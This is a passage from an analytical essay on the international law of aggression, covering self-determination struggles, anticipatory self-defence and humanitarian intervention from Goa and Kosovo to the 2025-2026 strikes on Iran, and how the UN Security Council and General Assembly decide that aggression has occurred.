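India's delegate, C. S. Jha, told the Security Council that Portugal had no valid title to land it had taken by conquest, and that India could not commit aggression against its own people. He cited Resolution 1514, but said India would hold to its view "Charter or no Charter". Adlai Stevenson replied for the United States that the Charter forbade force even for a just cause, and warned that ignoring this could destroy the UN. Seven of the Council's eleven members voted for a resolution calling for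 a ceasefire and an Indian withdrawal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. A rival draft to reject Portugal's complaint failed by seven votes to four. The General Assembly never condemned India, and Portugal recognised Indian sovereignty on 31 December 1974, seventeen days after the Assembly adopted the Definition.

Article 7 would have given India only a weak defence. The right to self-determination belonged to the people of Goa, and India did not hold a vote among them on whether to join India. India also sent its own army, which went well beyond the "political and material aid" that the Soviet delegate defended in 1974. Still, the UN's failure to act suggests that many states had little interest in protecting a colonial power's title.

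Governments were much less tolerant when the territory was part of an independent state. In December 1970 the Awami League, a party based in East Pakistan, won a majority in Pakistan's national election. The military government did not let it take power, and in March 1971 the army began a campaign of mass killing in the east. Bengali leaders declared independence as Bangladesh, and some ten million refugees fled to India. India trained and armed Bengali guerrillas. On 3 December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, and India launched a full invasion. The Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December.

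India argued that Pakistan had attacked first, that the flood of refugees was itself a kind of aggression, and that its forces were rescuing the Bengalis. The Soviet Union again used its veto to protect India in the Security Council. This time the General Assembly took up the matter, and on 7 December it voted 104 to 11, with 10 abstentions, to call for a ceasefire and for both armies to withdraw to their own side of the border. The resolution did not name an aggressor.

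Many of the governments that voted for withdrawal had recently won independence from colonial rule. They probably feared that parts of their own countries might try to secede with a neighbour's help. The Friendly Relations Declaration protects the territorial integrity of states whose governments represent the whole people, and the American delegate repeated this condition in 1974. Pakistan's military rulers hardly met it, so the Bengalis had a stronger claim than most secessionists. But the Declaration does not state that a neighbour may invade to enforce such a claim. Lawyers now discuss the case mostly as a possible precedent for humanitarian intervention. The UN admitted Bangladesh in September 1974.

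### Support for the movements in southern Africa

The liberation movements of southern Africa received more support at the UN than India had. African states set up a committee in Dar es Salaam in 1963 to channel money and weapons to them, and the Soviet Union, China and Cuba supplied arms and training. In 1965 the General Assembly invited all states to give "material and moral assistance" to liberation movements in colonial territories. Governments that sent weapons could argue that these counted as material assistance.

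The Security Council was more careful, but it sided with the states that sheltered the movements. In May 1978 South African forces killed hundreds of people in an attack on a camp at Cassinga, Angola, that belonged to SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. The Council condemned the invasion and commended Angola for supporting the Namibian people's "just and legitimate struggle". In June 1985 South African commandos killed twelve people in Gaborone, the capital of Botswana, in raids that South Africa said were aimed at the African National Congress. The Council called the attack an act of aggression and affirmed Botswana's right to shelter victims of apartheid.

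Neither resolution settles whether a state may arm guerrillas. Sheltering refugees is lawful on almost any view. Angola's support for SWAPO was also a special case, because the International Court of Justice had advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal. However, the Council did not treat Angola or Botswana as an aggressor for supporting these movements, and it did not accept that their support justified South African raids.

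### Who receives the rifles?

Suppose Northland sends 5,000 rifles and a team of instructors to guerrillas in a neighbouring territory, and helps them plan their attacks. If the guerrillas are fighting the elected government of an independent state, this could be aggression under clause (g), provided the attacks are serious enough and planning and arming them counts as "substantial involvement". If they are fighting a colonial power, Northland could invoke Article 7. On the Algerian reading, it would be doing its duty. On the American reading, Article 7 would not excuse help that otherwise counted as aggression, though the Security Council might take Northland's purpose into account.

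The drafters knew that Article 7 would matter most for Article 3(g). Syria would have preferred Article 7 to refer to that clause alone, while Turkey defended the reference to the whole of Article 3. France thought the logical solution would have been a plain guarantee that states supporting peoples in their struggle for freedom would not be accused of aggression. Australia, by contrast, worried that a badly balanced clause might excuse states that organised armed bands abroad.

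The judges in the Nicaragua case did not settle the matter either. The majority said the case did not concern decolonisation. In his dissent, Judge Schwebel took this as a hint that foreign intervention might be lawful in a colonial war, and rejected the idea. He accepted that states could give a people struggling for self-determination moral, political and humanitarian help, but not weapons or logistical support. This rule would be workable, but it would have made much of the aid that went to southern Africa unlawful.

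The alternative is to allow weapons for some movements and forbid them for others, which requires someone to classify the recipients. This was fairly easy for Angola or Mozambique, because the General Assembly had declared them non-self-governing territories. It is much harder when each side describes the same conflict differently. President Reagan called the contras freedom fighters, and the Soviet Union called its intervention in Afghanistan help for a friendly government.

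Few colonies remain, but the question still arises in Western Sahara. Algeria shelters and arms the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the territory. Morocco controls most of it and regards it as its own, while the UN still lists it as non-self-governing.

### Does Article 7 apply to the crime of aggression?

At Kampala in 2010, states added a definition of the crime of aggression to the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, as Article 8 bis. Wong (2016), in *The crime of aggression and public international law*, points out that they copied Articles 1 and 3 of the 1974 Definition almost word for word and omitted the rest, including Article 7. But under Article 8 bis, the listed acts qualify as aggression "in accordance with" Resolution 3314, and lawyers disagree about whether this phrase incorporates the omitted articles. Wong raises the question in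 general terms but concentrates on Articles 2, 4 and 6.

The phrase refers to the whole resolution, and Article 8 of the 1974 Definition requires each provision to be read in the context of the others. On this view, a court cannot apply clause (g) and ignore Article 7. The opposing view is that the negotiators selected the articles they wanted and could easily have copied Article 7 too. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2008), the chairman also invited comments on a suggestion to annex the text of Resolution 3314 to the Statute. The final amendments contain no such annex, but this is only weak evidence against including Article 7, because delegates may have thought the reference was enough.

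Article 22 of the Rome Statute also favours including Article 7 of Resolution 3314, because it requires judges to resolve ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. A minister charged with arming a liberation movement could argue that the statute's reference to the resolution is ambiguous and that the court should therefore apply Article 7. The judges would then have to define "struggle" and "support", which the drafters had avoided doing.

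People who lead or arm a liberation movement might not need an exemption to avoid conviction. The movement's leader usually cannot commit the crime of aggression, because it applies only to people who control a state's political or military action. A minister in another state who arms the movement can be convicted only if that state's act was a manifest violation of the UN Charter. States have disagreed for fifty years about whether such help is lawful, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it was plainly unlawful. An invasion like India's in Goa would be harder to defend on this ground.

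### The opinions on Chagos and the Palestinian territory

The International Court of Justice has strengthened the right to self-determination in two recent advisory opinions, which are authoritative but not binding. The first concerned the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain separated them from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on Diego Garcia. In February 2019 the Court advised that self-determination was already customary law in 1965 and that the separation did not reflect the free will of the people concerned. It concluded that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible, and that all UN members had to help complete the decolonisation of Mauritius.

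The Court did not discuss force, which was not at issue. Mauritius now had the kind of legal ruling India had lacked in 1961, but it continued to negotiate. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty and lease back Diego Garcia for 99 years.

The question of force was much more pressing in the second opinion, which the Court gave in July 2024. It advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. It found that Israel had annexed large parts of the territory and frustrated the Palestinians' right to self-determination. The Court considered that right a peremptory norm in cases of foreign occupation such as this one. It also advised that other states must not recognise the situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

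The Court also observed that occupation is itself a continued use of force on foreign territory. A supporter of armed struggle might conclude that an unlawful occupation is a continuing attack, much as some delegates argued about colonial rule in 1970. At the hearings that February, China's representative had said that Palestinians had an inalienable right to use force against foreign oppression. The Court did not address the argument, and it treated Israel's conduct in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 as outside the question before it. Any right to fight an occupation would be subject to the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians. The Court said that other states must not help maintain the occupation, but did not say whether they may arm people who resist it.

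## Are humanitarian intervention and anticipatory self-defence acts of aggression?

Almost every government that sends its forces abroad relies on Article 6 of the 1974 Definition, which leaves the UN Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged. A state that bombs its neighbour first can therefore argue that the Charter permitted the bombing, so it was not aggression.

Suppose Northland bombs an airfield in Southland because it expects an attack from there within hours. If the Charter allows self-defence before an attack, Northland has used force lawfully. If it does not, Northland is the presumed aggressor under Article 2 of the Definition. The two governments could therefore agree on the facts and the wording of the Definition but still disagree about whether Northland committed aggression, because they interpret the Charter differently.

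### The *Caroline* and the claims of a state that strikes first

The usual test for anticipatory self-defence comes from a dispute over the American steamer *Caroline*. In December 1837 the *Caroline* carried supplies from the New York shore to rebels against British rule in Canada, who held an island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December a British party crossed the river, seized the boat, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died.

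Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test in 1842 but argued that the raid had met it. He regretted that Britain had not apologised at once, and Webster did not pursue the matter further.

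The *Caroline* is an odd precedent for striking first, because the rebels were already fighting and states at the time could go to war for almost any reason. Some lawyers think Article 51 replaced the *Caroline* test in 1945 by allowing self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". O'Connell takes this view in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, and considers pre-emptive strikes unlawful unless the Security Council authorises them. Others reply that Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right that already covered imminent attacks. The International Court of Justice left the question open in the Nicaragua case because neither side had raised it.

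A state that strikes first may be making any of three claims:

- **The enemy has already launched its attack.** If American aircraft had sunk the Japanese carriers as they closed in on Pearl Harbor, few lawyers would now call the United States the aggressor.
- **An attack is imminent.** The enemy has decided to strike and is ready to, but has not yet moved. The *Caroline* test is meant for this situation, and many Western governments accept that a state may then act.
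- **A threat may mature later.** A hostile government is acquiring a dangerous weapon, though nobody can point to a planned attack. Lawyers call force on this ground preventive self-defence, and most states reject it.

### The Osirak reactor

Israel acted against a threat of the last kind on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons there for use against Israel, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive material over the city.

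The Council unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress, but it did not use the word "aggression". The General Assembly used the word that November, with Israel and the United States voting against.

The American vote in the Council mattered especially because the United States was Israel's main ally. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American view that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient ground for defensive force. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, gave the Council the narrower reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, a similar strike might be lawful once diplomacy had failed, as both governments later argued about Iran.

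### The 2002 strategy and the invasion of Iraq

The United States came close to endorsing preventive self-defence in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. The Bush administration argued that terrorists and hostile states would not visibly mass their armies before attacking, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It might act even without knowing where or when the enemy would strike, which removed most of the meaning from the word "imminent".

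The United States and Britain based their legal case for invading Iraq in March 2003 on earlier Security Council resolutions. Many people remember the invasion as an application of the doctrine of pre-emption, an impression that President Bush's speeches encouraged. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and had set the terms of a ceasefire in 1991. The two governments argued that Iraq had broken its duty to disarm under the ceasefire, which revived the authority to use force. Opponents replied that only the Council could revive it, and that the two governments had just abandoned an attempt to obtain a new resolution. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's Attorney General, had advised that international law did not recognise a right to pre-empt dangers that were not imminent.

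The states that invaded Iraq in 2003 found no stockpiles of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is a serious practical argument against preventive force, since governments with very large intelligence services misjudged the threat and could not undo the war. Governments can also misjudge an imminent attack, but outsiders can check troop movements and launch preparations more easily than a government's long-term intentions.

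In 2004 a panel of former officials advising the UN's Secretary-General accepted that a state could use force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. The panel wanted governments to ask the Security Council to deal with more distant threats, because allowing one state to act alone against them would mean allowing all states to do so.

### Israel and the United States strike Iran in June 2025

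Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists from 13 June 2025. At the start of the year, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days. They also thought Iran had not decided to build a bomb and would need at least a year to fit a warhead to a missile.

In a letter to the Security Council on 17 June, Israel cited an "existential and imminent threat" and "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Just Security notes that the letter did not expressly invoke self-defence or mention Article 51. The journal JUSTICE (2026) published a fuller account of Israel's legal position, which rested on two arguments. The first was that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not have to meet the conditions for starting to use force. The second was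 that Israel met those conditions anyway, because Iran was close to obtaining nuclear weapons and had openly declared its intention to destroy Israel. Israel denied that this was preventive self-defence.

Under the "last window" argument, a state may use force when it is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack itself is not imminent. The argument has some appeal, since a state that waits past that point can no longer stop the attack. But it depends on knowing that the attack would otherwise come, and when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iran had apparently not even decided to build a nuclear weapon. Israel had used similar reasoning to justify bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council rejected it.

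The claim that a war already existed is harder to dismiss. Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024, and armed groups it supported had been attacking Israel since October 2023. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) accepts this argument for June 2025, on the ground that Iran was substantially involved in these groups' aggression. But months had passed since the last direct exchange of fire, and a state of war does not by itself make each new campaign necessary or proportionate.

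The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June and claimed collective self-defence in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). Its case therefore depended largely on Israel's. In a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called the American justification a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence" and the strikes an act of aggression.

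When the Security Council met on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria, Iraq and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were lawful. Western governments were more evasive, and several affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without saying whether this attack counted as self-defence. Lawyers interviewed in Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran* worried that such statements implicitly supported Israel's broad idea of self-defence. Their worry is reasonable, but a government may avoid criticising an ally without accepting its legal argument.

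### Venezuela and the second attack on Iran

The United States attacked Venezuela on 3 January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. It had earlier told the Security Council that Maduro's alleged "narco-terrorism" threatened American security, but Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. Strikes Against Venezuela and the Credibility of the Anti-Aggression Norm* (2026) reports that officials described the operation as law enforcement. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) found that no exception to the ban on force applied, since Venezuela was not attacking the United States or about to do so. If drug trafficking counted as an armed attack because it kills many people, dozens of states could lawfully use force against each other.

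The attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 was a closer test of anticipatory self-defence. The United States and Israel struck again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring Arab states. President Trump said that Iran had been "going to attack first". Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, initially suggested that the United States expected Iran to retaliate against American forces if Israel attacked alone, but then backed away from this explanation. It would have set a dangerous precedent, because one ally could announce an attack and the other could claim self-defence against the likely reply. In its report to Congress, the White House (2026) said only that the threat had become "untenable".

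Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, gave the formal justification in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). Waltz called the operation the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and argued that any judgment of imminence must consider Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct". The examples began with the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Waltz also cited attacks by armed groups that Iran supported, and said the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

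A lawyer who once helped to draft such letters answered these points in Just Security. The fighting of June 2025 had ended in a ceasefire, so the United States was starting a new use of force. The letter identified no recent armed attack by Iran on Israel and did not explain why the acts of Hamas or the Houthis were attributable to Iran. The United States also had not exhausted diplomacy, since Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week.

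Past conduct can help show what a government intends, but it cannot show that an attack is imminent. In The Stratford Observer's *International law and the Iran War considered by UK's former Attorney General*, the former Attorney General says that "general enmity is not sufficient" and that governments with evidence of an imminent attack should set it out. Iran could have used the American argument to make at least as good a case for striking first, because the United States and Israel had bombed it eight months earlier and Trump had since threatened to do so again.

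Britain tried to keep out of the dispute by relying on an attack already under way. It did not join the first strikes, but on 1 March it let American forces use British bases to destroy Iranian launchers and missile depots, citing collective self-defence of countries that Iran was firing at (UK Government, 2026). This justification mattered because, under Article 3(f), a state that lends its territory for another's aggression commits aggression itself. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) objected that the British position mixed lawful self-defence with an unlawful war. A state may in principle defend a third country against unlawful retaliation, but destroying Iranian depots helped the American campaign as well as protecting the Gulf states.

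International lawyers broadly agreed that the February attack was unlawful, but governments were less willing to say so. Canada and Australia supported it, Spain and Italy said it was unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister acknowledged that the operation broke the rules but called it justified for global security. According to Just Security, Iran's killing of thousands of protesters that January helps explain this leniency, which recalls an older idea that an intervention can be "illegal but legitimate".

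### NATO's war over Kosovo

That phrase comes from the debate about Kosovo, then a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. While fighting Albanian separatists in 1998 and early 1999, Yugoslav and Serbian forces killed civilians and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Security Council demanded an end to the violence but did not authorise force, which Russia and China opposed. NATO nevertheless bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June 1999.

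Most NATO members avoided giving a precise legal theory for the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Britain called it an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, and Belgium defended it before the International Court of Justice as humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect another state's people from their own government. The Security Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft resolution demanding that NATO stop. Most Council members were thus unwilling to condemn the campaign, but they did not necessarily think it lawful.

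The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's prime minister initiated, found in 2000 that NATO's bombing campaign was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's population from long oppression. The finding of legitimacy is debatable, since Yugoslav forces expelled most of the roughly 850,000 Albanian refugees after the bombing began, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO. However, the refugees could return within weeks of the war's end.

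Under the 1974 Definition, an "illegal but legitimate" intervention corresponds to an unlawful use of force that the Security Council declines to call aggression, as Article 2 allows. States can therefore condone one intervention without creating a right to the next, but a government considering an intervention cannot know beforehand how others will judge it.

### The British conditions for Syria

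Britain has gone further than most states and maintains that humanitarian intervention can be lawful without the Security Council's approval. It published its conditions in August 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus:

1. There is convincing evidence, generally accepted by the international community as a whole, of extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale that requires urgent relief.
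2. It is objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
3. The force is necessary and proportionate to that aim, and strictly limited to it in time and scope.

Parliament voted against military action that month. In April 2018, Britain relied on the same conditions when it joined the United States and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons sites, a week after an attack on the town of Douma. International inspectors had not yet reached Douma. They attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2023, so Britain was probably right about the facts, but it had not waited for the kind of evidence its first condition seemed to require. The strikes also did little to protect Syrians from conventional weapons.

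Few states share Britain's view of the law. In 2000 the Group of 77, then made up of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in the UN Charter. At a UN summit in 2005, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities, but provided for force only through the Security Council. The United States failed to obtain an exemption for humanitarian force at Kampala in 2010.

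### Massacres and pretexts

Rwanda shows most clearly the case for a humanitarian intervention exception, because there the definition would have protected the state at the expense of its people. In 1994, extremists killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days. If a neighbour had sent in its army without the Security Council's approval, it would have been the presumed aggressor. The government organising the killing would not have been an aggressor, because Article 1 covers only force against another state.

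Governments failed to rescue the Tutsi because they did not want to risk their soldiers, not because the use of force was banned. The Security Council authorised a French operation in June 1994 once France offered one. States that intervened without approval were treated differently depending on how they behaved. Tanzania met little criticism when its army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. Vietnam, which removed the murderous Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia the same year, kept its troops there for a decade while the General Assembly repeatedly called for foreign forces to leave. Both governments justified their invasions mainly as self-defence.

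Opponents of humanitarian intervention argue that an invader can always find someone to rescue. Hitler claimed to be protecting oppressed Germans when he demanded part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and Russia invoked both genocide and self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Supporters reply that states also make false claims of self-defence, and nobody would abolish that right because of them. This is a fair point, but an armed attack happens at a particular time and place, whereas serious oppression exists in many countries at once, so an exception for oppression would give powerful states a much wider choice of targets.

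Anticipatory self-defence raises a similar dilemma. The League's military advisers recognised in 1923 that a small state may not survive a first blow, so it makes little sense to require it to wait for one. Just Security describes Israel's fear of Iran in these terms, and suggests that paralysis in the Security Council may revive a nineteenth-century "right of self-preservation" that put a state's survival above the law. It also warns of the obvious potential for abuse. If two rivals with missiles may each strike first out of fear, each has more reason to fear the other. Allowing force only against an imminent attack limits this danger, which becomes much worse if states may also strike at distant threats.

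### Evidence, conditions and an outside judge

An exception for imminent attacks could work if the state striking first had to identify a particular attack, with forces ready to carry it out and signs of a decision to use them. It would also have to show that waiting would remove its last chance to defend itself, and use force only to stop that attack. An outside body could not approve the strike in the few hours available, but it could examine the evidence afterwards. This review would be difficult where the evidence is secret intelligence, though the government could show it to independent inspectors in confidence. If it refused, the presumption that the first use of force is aggression should stand.

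Lack of time does not excuse a state from seeking prior approval to attack a weapons programme that may take a year or more to produce a bomb. There is time to inspect the programme and put the case to the Security Council. A veto may then block action against a real danger, but letting the worried state decide alone would allow another Iraq war.

States considering humanitarian intervention usually have some time to seek outside approval, since mass killing rarely begins without warning. The British conditions would be safer if an independent inquiry had to confirm the killing, and if the intervening state had to withdraw by a fixed date and give up any claim to territory or bases. Someone other than that state would still have to approve the operation. If the Security Council could not act, the General Assembly might approve it by a two-thirds majority, but states would have to accept that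 the Assembly can authorise force that the Charter otherwise forbids.

The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, allows its assembly of leaders to authorize intervention in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Member states consented to this in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether the Union would still need the UN Security Council's approval. In December 2015, the Union's Peace and Security Council planned to send 5,000 troops to Burundi, where political killings were increasing. Burundi's government said it would treat them as an invading force, and the following month the assembly decided not to send them without the government's consent.

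## Who decides that aggression has happened?

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether aggression has occurred. Dinstein wrote in 2012 that the Council had never made a formal finding of aggression, although its resolutions had sometimes used the word. The General Assembly has been more willing to name an aggressor, but it cannot order anyone to act on the finding.

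### The discretion in the texts

The Council's discretion was deliberate. The San Francisco committee responsible for these powers chose to leave the Council "the entire decision" on what counts as aggression, according to its report, quoted in *La agresión y los deberes del Consejo de Seguridad* (Pezzano, 2024). The committee feared that an aggressor would exploit the gaps in any list of forbidden acts, and that a list would make the Council act automatically and so use force too early.

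The 1974 Definition left this discretion intact, since Article 2 lets the Council decline to call a first use of force aggression and Article 4 lets it treat acts not on the list as aggression. The Assembly only recommended that the Council take account of the Definition "as appropriate". According to *Defining Aggression*, none of the negotiators disputed that the Council alone should have this authority, and Dinstein considers this latitude a key to the consensus.

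Unlawful force remains unlawful even if the Security Council declines to call it aggression. The attacking state is still responsible for breaking the ban on force, and the victim of an armed attack may still defend itself.

### Resolutions that used the word

Between 1973 and 1990 the Council used "aggression" or "aggressive acts" in more than twenty resolutions, which Pezzano lists by number:

| Target | Attacker | Resolutions |
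|---|---|---|
| Southern Rhodesia's neighbours, chiefly Zambia and Mozambique | Southern Rhodesia | 326 (1973), 386 (1976), 411 (1977), 424 (1978), 445 and 455 (1979) |
| Angola | South Africa | 387 (1976), 447 and 454 (1979), 475 (1980), 546 (1984), 567, 571, 574 and 577 (1985), 602 (1987) |
| Benin | Mercenaries | 405 (1977) |
| Seychelles | Mercenaries | 496 (1981), 507 (1982) |
| Lesotho | South Africa | 527 (1982), 580 (1985) |
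| Botswana | South Africa | 568 and 572 (1985) |
| Tunisia | Israel | 573 (1985), 611 (1988) |
| Foreign embassies in Kuwait | Iraq | 667 (1990) |

Most of these resolutions concern the white-minority governments of South Africa and Southern Rhodesia, which had few allies at the UN, and none concerns an attack by a permanent member of the Council. Israel had a powerful ally in the United States, which nonetheless abstained in October 1985 when the Council condemned the Israeli bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters near Tunis as "armed aggression".

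Pezzano agrees with Dinstein that none of these resolutions amounts to a formal finding of aggression under Article 39. The Council had already classified the situations in Rhodesia and South Africa as threats to the peace and did not change that classification. It condemned aggression by mercenaries against Benin and Seychelles without attributing their acts to any state. The Council also adopted most of the resolutions outside Chapter VII of the Charter, which begins with Article 39 and contains the Council's enforcement powers.

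Resolution 667 condemned Iraqi raids on embassies in occupied Kuwait. Some lawyers treat it as a finding of aggression because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII. Pezzano points out that the Spanish text uses "acts of aggression" but the English text uses only "aggressive acts", a phrase that does not appear in the Charter. Cuba's delegate found the wording excessive because the Council had not used such a term even for the invasion of Kuwait.

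### Invasions under a milder name

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council found a "breach of the peace". As Derechos notes, it could do so because the Soviet Union was absent. The Council used the same category for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. In 2000 it described the situation in Congo, where Rwandan and Ugandan troops were fighting, as a threat to the peace.

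The milder term did Kuwait very little harm, since a formal finding of aggression would have added blame but given the Council no new powers. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, recognised Kuwait's right of self-defence and authorised the war that freed it. In 1991 it held Iraq liable for the damage, and a UN commission eventually awarded claimants $52.4 billion.

The Council's neutrality matters more when the Council takes few other measures. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, the Council demanded a ceasefire from all parties. Alexander Orakhelashvili, an international lawyer whom Pezzano cites, objects that this treated a state defending itself the same as the state attacking it. Pezzano replies that the Council may ask a victim to stop fighting, provided the Council itself takes effective measures.

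The Council has been just as selective about the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. On 11 March it adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain drafted for the Gulf states and Jordan, on Iran's missile and drone strikes against them. According to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026), the Council determined that these strikes breached international law and were a serious threat to peace. Thirteen members voted in favour. China and Russia abstained because the text ignored the attack on Iran, according to Agence France-Presse's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). The Council rejected a Russian draft that called on all sides to de-escalate. Iran's ambassador, quoted in JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations*, complained that his country was the main victim of "a clear act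 of aggression".

The resolution's criticism of Iran may well be right, since the Gulf states were entitled to object to missiles landing on their ports. But the resolution omits how the war started, which is the first consideration under Article 2 of the 1974 Definition.

### How the veto works

A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, and no member can veto a procedural decision. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member accused of aggression can therefore vote on the accusation.

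A draft can also fail without a veto. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two votes on 30 October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft that supported Moroccan sovereignty over the territory. A Russian draft to extend the UN's peacekeeping mission in the territory then received only three votes, so the United States did not need its veto.

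On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored Russia's aggression. The sponsors had softened the text to keep China from voting against it, replacing "condemns" with "deplores" and removing a reference to Chapter VII. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia cast the only vote against, and its veto defeated the draft.

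Permanent members have also used the veto to protect other states from a finding of aggression. In 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft that would have classified South Africa's occupation of Namibia as aggression under Article 39. In January 1982 the United States vetoed a similar draft on Israel's decision to extend its law to the Golan Heights, which it had captured from Syria. Governments have little reason to propose a text that they know will fail, and Pezzano also lists wars in which nobody tried to obtain a finding, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the Russian invasion of Georgia in 2008.

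### Uniting for Peace

The Soviet Union returned to the Council in August 1950 and could then block further decisions on Korea. That November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it take over when a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, which can meet within 24 hours of the request. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, including armed force.

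Lawyers disagree about whether the Assembly may also decide that aggression has occurred. Dinstein thinks it goes beyond the Charter when it tries to do the Council's work. Pezzano argues that aggression exists in law whether or not the Council has identified it, so the Assembly can recognise it too. The Assembly acted on this view after the 1982 veto, when it declared Israel's decision on the Golan Heights an act of aggression and cited both Article 39 and the 1974 Definition. Pezzano's position is stronger as long as the Assembly only states an opinion and recommends a response, but it would be harder to defend if the Assembly tried to impose sanctions.

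On 27 February 2022, the Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly on Ukraine. Russia voted against this but could not veto it because the decision was procedural. On 2 March the Assembly deplored "in the strongest terms" Russia's aggression against Ukraine and demanded that it withdraw. The vote was 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions. Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against. The resolution quoted Article 1 of the 1974 Definition, which, according to Pezzano, the Assembly had not cited for decades.

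The Assembly was more cautious about Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade from its territory. Article 3(f) covers this conduct, but the resolution only deplored Belarus's "involvement" in an unlawful use of force.

### A debate after every veto

In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a Liechtenstein proposal that requires it to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The permanent member that cast the veto does not have to attend or change its vote, and the Assembly cannot override the veto.

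The rule has worked as intended, within these limits. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran, which had received eleven votes (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The Assembly debated the veto two weeks later. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) adds that other vetoes in recent years have blocked attempts to end the wars in Gaza and Iran. The debates make a veto more embarrassing, but there is little sign that states use the veto less often because of them.

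### The split votes on Ukraine

The March 2022 majority depended partly on American support. On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, the Assembly considered two rival drafts. Ukraine and European states proposed one that recalled Russia's aggression and the demand for withdrawal. The United States, which was starting peace talks with Russia, proposed a short text calling for a swift end to "the conflict" without identifying Russia as the invader.

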